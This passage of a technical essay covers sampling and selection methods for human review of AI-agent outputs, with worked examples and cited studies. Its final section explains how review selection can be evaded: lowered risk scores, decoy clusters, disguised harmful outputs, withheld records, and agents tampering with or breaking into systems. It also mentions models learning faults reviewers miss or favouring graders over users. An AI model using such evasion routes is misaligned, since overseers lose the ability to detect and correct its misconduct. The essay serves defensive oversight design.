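Weighting by risk also fails when the score misses a kind of risk. If the monitor gives the password outputs a risk of 0, group D's gain falls from 1.2 to 0. The picks are then A, B and C, with 0.08 expected failures. Even a fourth review would reach group D only by chance, because second copies from the other groups also have a gain of 0.

A minimum weight, m, fixes this by counting each output as max(r(i), m). Any m above 0 puts D in fourth place, ahead of the copies. D cannot rank higher, because group C is four times as large and its outputs have at least the same weight. A minimum weight therefore restores only the protection that plain facility location provides.

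Setting m too high discards useful risk scores:

| Minimum weight | First three picks if D's score is correct | D's place if its score is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, A, B | Last |
| 0.01 | D, A, B | Fourth |
| 0.05 | A, B, D | Fourth |
| 0.20 | A, B, C | Fourth |

Above m = 0.15, group C overtakes D even when the monitor has scored D correctly. If the team has measured how often outputs that the monitor labels safe are faulty, that rate is a reasonable minimum.

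Bae and colleagues calibrate the unreliable weights. They divide the model's raw scores by a number, called the temperature, which they choose so that the model's confidence best matches its accuracy on labelled images. When labels are few and the model is poor, the temperature is usually high, which makes the weights almost equal. With a fixed temperature and a fixed similarity width, their method did slightly worse than plain coverage at small and medium budgets, but calibration improved it at every budget.

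### Add a risk term to a coverage term

A designer can also keep risk and coverage separate and add them:

G(S) = the sum of r(j) over the selected outputs + λ × the facility-location score of S.

Here the risk belongs to the selected output itself, so a bland representative earns no credit for its neighbours' risk. The number λ sets how much coverage counts. In the 100-output example, it changes the result completely:

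| λ | Picks, in order | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, D, C | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | D, A, D | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | A, B, D | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | A, B, C | 0.08 |

The usual mistake is to choose λ on one pool and use it on another. An output's risk can't exceed 1, but its coverage gain grows with the pool. If the agent produced ten times as many transcripts in the same proportions, λ = 0.01 would select A, B and C, and the expected number of failures in the selection would fall from 1.21 to 0.08. Dividing the coverage score by the pool size prevents this.

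This form is less affected by a blind spot in the risk scores. At λ = 0.05, a risk score of 0 for group D only moves it from third place to fourth, even without a minimum weight, because the coverage term does not depend on risk.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Select Smarter, Not More*, proved that such a score keeps the 63% guarantee as long as the individual scores, the similarities and λ are never negative. They used it for automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program tries many wordings of an instruction and keeps those with the best test results. In each round, their scheduler chooses 20 of about 200 test examples. The first term measures how well an example separates the two best prompts so far, and the weight on coverage declines over time:

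λ = 0.5 ÷ (1 + α × rounds completed).

With α = 1, the weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 after one round and to 0.1 after four. Coverage counts most at the start, when there are too few results to show which examples are informative. For the same reason, the scheduler picks examples at random for the first two or three rounds. After that it replaces at most five examples per round, and only when a swap raises the score by more than a set amount.

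Removing the coverage term lowered accuracy on all five tasks in a follow-up test, from an average of 0.885 to 0.822. Ma and colleagues credit coverage with only 0.8 percentage points, but that figure matches the gap between the version without coverage and the version without the random start (0.830), not the 6.4-point drop from the full system.

The case for a *declining* weight is weaker. A version with a constant weight averaged 0.757, but it also kept the two settings that control swaps constant, so the test can't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of those settings. The scores were also noisy. On one set of mathematics problems, the full system scored from 0.716 to 0.909 in different batches of runs with the same budget.

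### Set quotas for groups

Quotas guarantee each group some reviews, whatever its risk scores. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, used them to choose training questions for which to buy explanations from GPT-4. Their method divides the questions into 16 regions by clustering and gives each region

quota = the larger of a minimum and (the region's share of the pool × the budget),

then adjusts the quotas so that they add up to the budget. The minimum is one question, or a tenth of an equal share if that is more. Within each region, the method ranks questions by

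0.5 × difficulty + 0.5 × distance from the nearest of a few widely spaced examples.

With ten reviews in the 100-output example, rounding down gives groups A, B, C and D quotas of 6, 3, 0 and 0. Raising C and D to the minimum of one each brings the total to 11, so A's quota drops to 5. Reviewers then read 5, 3, 1 and 1 outputs from the four groups and find 0.76 failures on average. Ten random reviews would find 0.28, and the ten riskiest outputs would contain 1.6. With three reviews, no quota rule can cover all four groups.

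Quotas work only if the grouping isolates the fault. If the clustering had merged the password outputs with the eight configuration changes, one random review of the merged group would find a password output only 20% of the time. Unless someone revises the quotas, reviewers also keep checking groups that have proved harmless.

The effect on the greedy guarantee depends on how the designer measures coverage. If each group has its own coverage score, greedy selection within each quota still guarantees 63% of the best total. If outputs can cover members of other groups, ordinary greedy selection guarantees only half of the best score. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) describes continuous greedy, which restores the 63% guarantee but requires much more computation. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking by difficulty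 and distance has no such guarantee.

Le and colleagues' evidence for the selection rule is thin. Three small models averaged 33.3% on four-choice medical questions when the method selected the examples for GPT-4 to explain, compared with 27.8% with random selection. Guessing would score 25%. Another table in the paper lists the same three scores under different models, so the results for individual models are unreliable. The paper also says that an equal mix of difficulty and distance beat either one alone, but the table it cites compares the full method only with random selection. Calculating the difficulty score requires the correct answer in advance, which a review team doesn't have.

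A softer alternative to quotas is to total the selected risk in each group, take the square root of each total and add up the results. Dutta and colleagues explain that the square root preserves submodularity, so the 63% guarantee holds. In the 100-output example, the first D output adds 0.77, the second adds 0.32 and a C output adds 0.22, so the picks match the top three by risk. If there were ten password outputs with a risk of 0.60, a reviewer using a ranking by risk would read all ten before anything else, but one using the square-root rule would read three and then move on to group C.

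### When reading times differ

If some outputs take longer to read than others, greedy selection picks outputs by gain per hour of reading, then compares its set with the best single output and keeps the better one, as it does for plain facility location. When an output doesn't fit in the remaining time, the algorithm should skip it and continue with shorter ones.

Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β⋆≈0.42944* that this method always reaches at least 42.9% of the best possible score. The best earlier bound was 42.7%, already well above the 32% in the proof that Smola cites. Stopping at the first output that doesn't fit, instead of skipping it, lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. The worst cases involve very long outputs. If no output takes more than a share δ of the available time, greedy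 selection alone reaches at least 1 − e^(−(1 − δ)) of the best possible score. With 40 hours of review and no transcript longer than two hours, that is 61%.

Greedy selection can still leave out long transcripts that are worth reading. Suppose reviewers have 2.5 hours, and an output takes 15 minutes to read in group A, 30 minutes in B or C and two hours in D. With risk weights, the gains per hour for A to D are 2.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Greedy selection takes one output each from A, B and C, which leaves too little time for D. This set scores 1.6 and D alone scores 1.2, so the final comparison keeps the set. Reviewers then find 0.08 failures on average. Reading one output each from A and D would have scored 1.8 and found 0.61.

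When the worst case matters, Baliga and colleagues recommend a variant of the greedy selection. At every stage, it also tries adding the best single output that fits, and it keeps the best set it finds. This guarantees at least 50% of the best possible value. Here it would find A and D by trying D when only A has been selected.

### Updating the selection as verdicts arrive

So far the selection is complete before anyone starts reading. If reviewers work through the outputs one at a time, each verdict can improve the next choice. Nguyen and Garnett revise the risk of each unread output with a simple rule:

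estimated risk = (starting estimate + faulty neighbours) ÷ (1 + reviewed neighbours),

where the neighbours are the outputs most similar to it. If a reviewer finds a fault in one password output, the estimate for the other rises from 0.60 to 1.60 ÷ 2 = 0.80. If the output is sound, the estimate falls to 0.30. The rule gives the starting estimate the weight of a single verdict, so one fault would raise a neighbouring routine edit from 0.01 to 0.505. Where faults are rare, the starting estimate probably deserves more weight, as in Bansal and Weld's version.

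Revised estimates help only if faults resemble one another. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) tested several selection methods on finding spoilers in Goodreads book reviews. Spoilers are specific to each book, so they were spread almost evenly among the other text. With 2,000 labels, models trained on the selected examples did no better than those trained on random ones. With 100,000 labels they did worse, although two of the methods kept finding more spoilers.

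The team must then decide whether to follow a discovery or look elsewhere. The bandit search for confident mistakes makes this choice between groups, but it values a tenth copy of a fault as much as a first example. Under Nguyen and Garnett's logarithmic score, the value of a check is

estimated risk × [log(2 + m) − log(1 + m)],

where m is the number of faults of that kind already found. After one find, a check with a 0.80 chance of finding another is worth 0.32, while a check with a 0.05 chance of finding a new kind is worth 0.03. After ten finds, the 0.80 chance is worth only 0.07, the same as a 0.10 chance of finding something new.

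After reviewers find a risky output, risk-weighted facility location can't direct them to a near-copy of it. Once they have read one of the two password outputs, the other is already fully covered, so selecting it adds nothing to the objective, even with a revised risk of 0.80. With a separate risk term, selecting it would still add 0.80.

Once choices depend on earlier verdicts, the 63% guarantee no longer applies to the search as a whole. Nguyen and Garnett proved that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result, because a few unremarkable items may hold the only clue to a large group of targets. For each possible verdict on an item, their method estimates how much could then be found if the rest of the budget were used at once. In the drug search with nine rare classes, it found less at first than a method that looked only one step ahead, but finished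 with a higher score, 23.4 against 19.1. Exploring is more useful while there is still budget left to act on what it reveals.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) combines a risk filter with updated predictions to find questions that an AI model gets wrong. A statistical model, built partly from other AI models' past results, predicts the chance of failure on each question and how uncertain that prediction is. ProEval keeps the questions whose predicted failure score is above a threshold and tests the most uncertain of them. Each result changes the predictions for similar questions and makes them less uncertain. If two questions have a similarity of 0.9, a noise-free result on one leaves the other with 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its original variance, so ProEval is unlikely to test a near-copy next. Greedy selection with a DPP uses the same calculation.

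Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions per run from StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ranges cover two versions of the predictor. A higher diversity score means more varied failures.

| Questions | Selection | Share that failed | Tests to first failure | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ProEval | 46–48% | 3–4 | 0.51–0.54 |
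| StrategyQA | Random | 17.3% | 9.3 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | ProEval | 28–30% | 4 | 0.55–0.58 |
| GSM8K | Random | 7.0% | 11.7 | 0.59 |

ProEval found about three to four times as many failures as random selection, though the failures were slightly less varied. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with testing the questions most likely to fail, so the benefit of choosing uncertain ones is unclear. The task was also easier than searching for rare faults, because failures were common and the predictor could draw on earlier evaluations.

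In another version of ProEval, a bandit algorithm chose topics and an AI model wrote new questions about them. On StrategyQA-style questions, one variant produced more varied failures than unguided writing (0.74 against 0.64), but fewer of them (26% against 30.3%). Pushing the search towards new topics can use up tests that would have found more failures elsewhere.

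## Keeping a random share to estimate failure rates

The share of faults in a targeted selection doesn't show how common faults are in the pool. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, for example, a better version of ProEval would have found more failures even if the model under test had stayed the same.

A targeted selection can also hide a large change in the failure rate. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 100 are faulty in one week and 1,000 in the next. If 40 of the 50 outputs with the highest risk scores are faulty in both weeks, reviewers who read only those 50 will not see that failures have become ten times as common.

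The number of faults found can also change while the failure rate stays the same. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic occasionally updates its monitoring filters without evaluating the effect on recall, the share of harmful outputs that the filters catch. If reviewers then confirm fewer faults, the agents may have improved or the filters may be missing more.

Coverage has a similar problem. With four reviews in the 100-output example, facility location picks one output from each group. Their average chance of failure is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.60) ÷ 4 = 17%, about six times the true rate of 2.8%. Weighting each verdict by the size of its group would correct this if people read a random member of each group. But in a real pool, facility location favours the most central member, which may fail less often than unusual ones.

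To estimate a failure rate, a company needs to spend part of its review budget, the *random share*, on outputs drawn at random with known probabilities. Random selection is also harder to game.

### Simple random sampling

The simplest method gives every output the same chance of review and uses the share of faulty outputs in the sample to estimate the failure rate. If the true rate is p and reviewers check k outputs from a large pool, the estimate's standard error, or typical distance from p, is about √(p(1 − p) ÷ k). With a rate of 2.8% and 50 reviews, that is 2.3 percentage points, almost as large as the rate, and the sample has a 24% chance of containing no faulty outputs.

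If reviewers find no faults in a random sample of k outputs, the sample still sets an upper limit on the fault rate. If that rate were p, the chance of finding no faults would be (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3 ÷ k.

| Random reviews, all clean | Highest rate not ruled out | Time needed at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 week |
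| 300 | 1.0% | 6 weeks |
| 2,600 | 0.12% | 1 year |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11.5 years |

In a pool of 50 million transcripts, a 5.8% failure rate would mean 2.9 million faulty ones. A week of 50 clean reviews is therefore very weak evidence of safety. Combining reviews from several weeks helps only while the agent and its work stay much the same. After a major model update, the old reviews may no longer apply.

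The limits also assume that reviewers recognise every fault. If they miss 30% of the faults they read, 50 clean reviews rule out only failure rates above 8.3%. Finding fault with sound outputs matters even more when real faults are rare. Reviewers who wrongly fault 1% of sound outputs would report a failure rate of about 1% for an agent that never fails, however many outputs they read. A second reader should therefore check every fault reported in the random share.

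### Unequal chances and reweighting

Random selection doesn't have to give every output the same chance. A team can read risky outputs more often and correct for this afterwards, as long as it records each output's inclusion probability, π(i). The estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × the sum, over the faulty outputs found, of 1 ÷ π(i).

This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. A reviewed output that is faulty and had a 10% chance of review counts as ten, because reviewers read on average only one in ten such outputs. Each faulty output in the pool contributes 1 ÷ π(i) with probability π(i), its chance of review, and 0 otherwise. It therefore adds 1 on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

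Suppose a team has 20 reviews for the 100-output example. It reads both D outputs and draws four of the eight in C, six of the 30 in B and eight of the 60 in A. If it finds one fault in D and one in C, the raw rate is 2 ÷ 20 = 10%. The weighted count divides each fault by the share of its group that was reviewed, which gives 1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 0.5 = 3 faults, so the estimated rate is 3 ÷ 100 = 3%.

Every output needs some chance of being reviewed, or its faults can never enter the estimate. Very small chances also make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs (1%) are faulty, and a monitor flags 180 outputs, including 90 of the faulty ones. The team gives each flagged output a 50% chance of review and each of the others a 0.1% chance, which comes to about 100 reviews. Reviewers have a 99% chance of seeing none of the ten faults that the monitor missed, and the estimate is then about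 0.9%. If they find one, it counts as 1,000 faults and raises the estimate by ten percentage points. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually a little low and occasionally far too high.

Mixing the risk-based chances of review with equal ones prevents such extreme weights. The table compares three ways to allocate about 100 reviews across this pool, with a separate random decision for each output.

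| Rule | Chance if flagged | Chance if not flagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1% | 1% | 1.0 points |
| Risk-based chances | 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 points |
| Average of the two | 25.5% | 0.55% | 0.46 points |

The risk-based rule does no better here than giving every output an equal chance of review, because ten missed faults cause nearly all of its error. The mixture cuts the standard error by more than half.

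*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) developed a general version of this approach, in which people label the items a model is least sure about and the estimate uses the model's predictions for the rest. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) found that this could do worse than giving every item an equal chance of being labeled when the model judged its own uncertainty badly. Its method combines the two sampling rules, using the mixture with the smallest estimated error. The paper proved that, with enough data and a good estimate of the model's errors, this mixture is never worse than either rule alone. On a survey about presidential approval, where a poorly trained model guided the sampling, the mixture beat both.

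Mixing may still not be enough when faults are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested sampling methods on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With each method, they checked about 2.5% of the transactions and calculated a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true fraud rate in 95% of repeated runs.

| How the method chose transactions | Intervals containing the true rate |
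|---|---|
| Equal chances | 92.1% |
| Zrnic and Candès's method, in sequence | 82.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4% |

The last method comes from *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026). All three guided methods already spread half of the selection probability equally over all cases. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause was the small number of frauds, made worse by the model's confident mistakes. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these were unlikely to be selected. A sample that missed them would make the fraud rate look too low and the estimate look more certain than it was.

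A company that can run the model again can also estimate how often it would behave harmfully on chosen prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by generating outputs from a less safe model, which produces the harmful behaviour more often, and reweighting them to estimate the original model's rate. This method doesn't measure the failure rate in a pool of past outputs.

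### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

*Stratified sampling* divides the pool into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. The estimate is the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by group size. Every output in a group has the same chance of review, so the team can control the weights directly.

The most precise way to divide the reviews, if the groups' failure rates are known, is *Neyman allocation*. It gives each group a number of reviews proportional to

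group size × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the group's failure rate and the square root is the standard deviation of its verdicts. A group needs more reviews if it is large or if its outputs vary more. With 20 reviews, the 100-output example works out as follows:

| Group | Outputs | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Reviews before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.099 | 5.97 | 9.3 |
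| B | 30 | 0.140 | 4.20 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 0.218 | 1.74 | 2.7 |
| D | 2 | 0.490 | 0.98 | 1.5 |

Rounding gives 9, 6, 3 and 2 reviews. Nearly half go to the safest group, because a small error in its estimated failure rate affects 60% of the pool. The same rule explains why Ijiri and Kaplan split checks 200 to 100 between two equal halves of a set of accounts. One half had four times the error rate of the other, which means about twice the standard deviation when errors are rare.

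In a much larger pool with the same proportions, a simple random sample of 20 reviews would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Dividing the reviews in proportion to group size would reduce it to 3.2, and Neyman allocation would reduce it to 2.9. Simple random sampling would need about 33 reviews to reach 2.9.

In practice, the team has to estimate the failure rates from risk scores or past reviews. If the monitor gives group D a risk of 0, Neyman allocation gives it no reviews, and the estimated failure rate falls to 1.6% on average. Every group should therefore get a minimum number of reviews, preferably at least two, since the team can't estimate the variation within a group from a single verdict.

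### Correcting the monitor's count

A monitor can judge far more outputs than people can, but the share it flags is not the failure rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relationship as

share flagged = p × (share of faults caught) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate).

For example, suppose 2% of outputs are faulty. A monitor that catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones would flag 2.78% of all outputs.

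Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct this bias with a small random sample that both the monitor and people have judged:

estimated rate = share of the pool flagged − (share of the sample flagged − share of the sample that people judge faulty).

Suppose people read 500 random outputs and find 10 faulty, while the monitor flags 14 of the same 500. The monitor overstates the failure rate in this sample by 4 ÷ 500 = 0.8 percentage points, so its estimate of 2.78% is corrected to 2.78% − 0.8% = 1.98%. The method requires no assumption about the monitor's accuracy, but it does require a sample that represents the pool. If people checked only flagged outputs, they would remove the false alarms but never see the faults the monitor failed to flag, and the estimate would average 1.8%.

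The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (monitor − human) ÷ k + variance of the monitor's verdicts ÷ n).

When the monitor has judged millions of outputs, the second term is close to zero. The width of the interval then depends on how often the monitor and the reviewers disagree. In the example, the interval is about ±0.95 points, compared with ±1.23 for the 500 human verdicts alone.

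The correction can also make an estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the monitor a weight, λ:

estimated rate = share of the sample that people judge faulty + λ × (share of the pool flagged − share of the sample flagged).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the monitor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the monitor is biased. The next table shows how many ordinary random reviews equal one review under each version, for the same monitor in three very large pools.

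| Faulty outputs | Share flagged | Value of a review, λ = 1 | Value of a review, best λ | Squared correlation with human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 2.8% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.07 |

When 0.1% of outputs are faulty, false alarms far outnumber real faults, and the original method wastes nine tenths of the reviewers' work. Even the best weight adds only 8% to the value of a review. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that an AI judge's squared correlation with human scores should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. By that rule, the monitor in the table is useful when 2% of outputs are faulty but too poor to use when 0.1% are, even though its error rates are the same in both cases.

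Arawjo's software also does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. For rare faults, 15 is far too few. If 0.1% of outputs are faulty, a random sample of that size would contain no faults 98.5% of the time.

An older correction solves Fiedler's equation for p:

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of faults caught − false-alarm rate).

With this formula, a team could measure the monitor's error rates once and reuse them every week. But if the false-alarm rate rose unnoticed from 1% to 1.1%, the formula would estimate a true failure rate of 0.1% as 0.21%. The monitor's error rates can also differ between the models it reviews. When Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions, the formula's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore measure the monitor's errors again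 with new human verdicts.

### Active testing on language models

*Active testing* measures a model's performance by using a second model, the surrogate, to choose which items people should label. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for large models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. An item's chance of selection is proportional to the error the surrogate predicts for the tested model on that item.

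Since they draw items one at a time and never repeat one, the weights have to allow for the shrinking pool. The m-th of k items gets the weight

1 + [(n − k) ÷ (n − m)] × [1 ÷ ((n − m + 1) × q) − 1],

where q is the chance of drawing it at that step. For the first of 20 draws from 100 items, an equal chance would be 1%, which gives a weight of 1. An item with a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.35, and one with a 0.1% chance gets 8.3.

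Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, with up to 400 labels. In the median case, the squared error of their estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling, so random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to do as well. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model with 70 billion. They estimated the average *log loss*, which penalises a model heavily for giving the right answer a low probability, so the gain may be different for a simple failure rate.

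The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate helped test a model of the same size on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Wrong labels caused the failure. Berrada and colleagues found incorrect labels on 75% of the 45 items with the highest losses, and on 67% of the 136 with the highest losses. Removing all 136 from the pool of 10,000 solved the problem.

The weights probably explain why so few bad labels did so much damage. An item is unlikely to be selected if the tested model and the surrogate both confidently give the right answer. If it is selected and its label is wrong, it counts as a large error with a large weight. The smaller surrogate worked well on the same data. In a review of AI outputs, one mistaken verdict on an output that the monitor confidently passed could distort the estimate in the same way, so the outputs with the largest weights most need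 a second reader.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this approach did not carry over to models that write out their answers. When they adapted it to four benchmarks, it was no better than uniform random sampling on any of them. They first attributed this to the usual uncertainty score, which rises when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, but a score based on meaning didn't help. They concluded that the problem was the individual weights, because the surrogate was often confident about questions on which the tested model was not.

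Their alternative uses groups instead of individual weights:

1. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and its uncertainty is the entropy of the different answers.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size, from least to most uncertain.
3. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size × (√(c(1 − c)) + 0.75), where c is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
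4. People label a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights the groups by size.

The third step is Neyman allocation with the surrogate's agreement in place of the unknown failure rate. Because the square root is never above 0.5, adding 0.75 limits each group's sampling rate to at most 1.67 times any other's, apart from rounding. This prevents the extreme weights that spoiled the earlier method.

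With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than under uniform sampling. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic subjects) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
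| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. In a closer test on MMLU-Redux, grouping the questions and dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 91.4% of uniform sampling's. The adjusted allocation reduced it to 83.7%, and true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing all the answers, reduced it to 82.8%. Neyman allocation is the theoretical optimum, but with 100 labels the adjusted allocation had less error (80.7% versus 85.7%), so differences of a few points may be noise or rounding.

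Liu and colleagues used only questions with answers that a program could check. Judgments about an agent's transcript are more open to dispute, and serious faults are much rarer than wrong answers on these benchmarks. A saving of 23% would also help little with rare faults, because it would make 50 reviews as informative as about 65, while ruling out a fault rate of 0.01% takes 30,000.

More elaborate methods don't reliably beat simple ones. Apart from the fraud data, Wu and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It was more precise than uniform sampling on five of the seven, but more precise than prediction-powered inference with equal chances on only four. Updating the prediction model after each label helped on some datasets and hurt on others. A team can check whether a more elaborate method would help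 with its own outputs by replaying the methods on past reviews, provided those reviews came from a random sample.

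## When the selection can be gamed

A selection rule that works on past outputs may stop working once someone has a reason to avoid review. Users who misuse an AI system can reword their requests or spread them over several accounts. A company under outside audit can decide which models and records the auditors see. A model's outputs can also shift if its training rewards whatever reviewers don't mark down.

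A model can game the selection without planning to. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. If reviewers mark down only the faults they notice, training favours outputs whose faults they miss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

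### Lowering the score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If schools used that number to choose pupils, parents could fill the attic with unread books, and it would no longer predict how well their children would do.

"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game with two moves. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" then changes its input if it gains more than it loses by doing so. The Jury wants to classify the *original* input correctly, so it has to allow for the change in advance.

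Suppose a team reviews every output with a risk score above 0.5, and anyone can alter an output to lower its score by up to 0.2. Harmful outputs that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 can then escape review. Moving the cutoff to 0.3 brings them back into review, because only outputs that started at 0.5 or below can now avoid it. But the team will also review harmless outputs that score between 0.3 and 0.5, unless their senders alter them too.

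This works when the cost of a change depends in a simple way on the starting and finishing points, as with buying books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method with close to the best possible accuracy. For arbitrary costs, even getting near the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method can always find even a classifier that small changes wouldn't improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, which researchers believe they are not.

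A top-k ranking uses the order of the scores rather than a cutoff, so it can miss harmful outputs when their scores fall further than the rest. In the 100-output example, an attacker who lowers the password outputs' scores to 0.01 creates the same blind spot as a monitor that misjudges them. An attacker can also leave those scores unchanged and add three harmless decoys that the monitor scores above 0.60. Ranking by uncertainty has the same two weaknesses, except that the decoys would need to score close to 0.5.

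The best protection is a score built on things that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message but can't remove the link to malware without defeating the message's purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and when its assumptions about how hard features are to change were inaccurate. An agent that steals data can describe the transfer however it likes, but it still has to send the data somewhere. A risk score based on files opened and connections made should therefore be harder to lower than one based on the agent's explanations.

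### Changing the pool

Coverage methods depend on what else is in the pool, even though they don't use the risk score. Suppose someone adds ten near-identical harmless outputs of a new kind to the 100-output example. Facility location with four reviews now picks from the groups of 60, 30, 10 and 8, and misses both password outputs in group D. Under a k-DPP with three reviews, 7,000 of the 46,600 possible sets contain a D output, so the chance of selecting one falls from 25.9% to 15.0%.

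Other changes to the pool or to the D outputs have very different effects. The table gives the chance that reviewers read at least one D output, assuming that the monitor gives the added outputs low scores and the k-DPP doesn't use risk scores.

| Change | Risk ranking, k = 3 | Random, k = 3 | Facility location, k = 4 | k-DPP, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.9% | 100% | 25.9% |
| 10 near-identical harmless outputs | 100% | 5.4% | 0% | 15.0% |
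| 10 harmless outputs, all unlike each other | 100% | 5.4% | 100% | 13.8% |
| 60 more routine edits | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 25.0% |
| D outputs made similar to routine edits | 100% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| D outputs given a risk score of 0.01 | 0% | 5.9% | 100% | 25.9% |

Facility location is easy to defeat with a clump of similar outputs but not with scattered ones, because an output that resembles nothing else adds only one point. The attack also takes few outputs. Three near-identical ones would have been enough, since they add three points and group D adds two. With 50 reviews, 141 harmless outputs in 47 such groups would keep D out.

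Disguise hurts selection more than dilution does. If the similarity measure doesn't distinguish password outputs from routine edits, facility location and the k-DPP both do worse than random selection, because they avoid selecting a second output from what looks like the same group. Random selection's results change least across the table, though its chance of finding a password output is low to begin with.

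A company under audit can more simply leave outputs out of the pool. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside evaluators were until recently often given only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Their pool therefore excluded incidents during development. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which the auditor sees summary statistics with noise added to protect people's privacy. It proves that a developer who responds to these statistics can create blind spots.

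In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. The team has "scoped rules of access", but it is allowed to publish what those rules stopped it from seeing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Permission to publish those limits matters especially for sampling, because an auditor can calculate a failure rate only for the pool it drew from, and readers need to know how that pool differs from everything the company's models did.

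Agents may also be able to alter the records that overseers review. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the model, an audit creates a danger only if agents expect it, have access to the record and think they might get away with tampering, so denying them access is enough to remove the danger, whatever they believe about the audit.

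### How much review makes misconduct unprofitable

Game theorists use inspection games to work out how often an inspector has to check. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and has spread to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

Let b be the gain from misconduct that nobody reviews, c the loss if a reviewer catches it, and p the chance of review. On average, misconduct then brings

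(1 − p) × b − p × c.

This is zero when p = b ÷ (b + c), so deterrence needs a review probability at least that high.

| Loss if caught, as a multiple of the gain | Review probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
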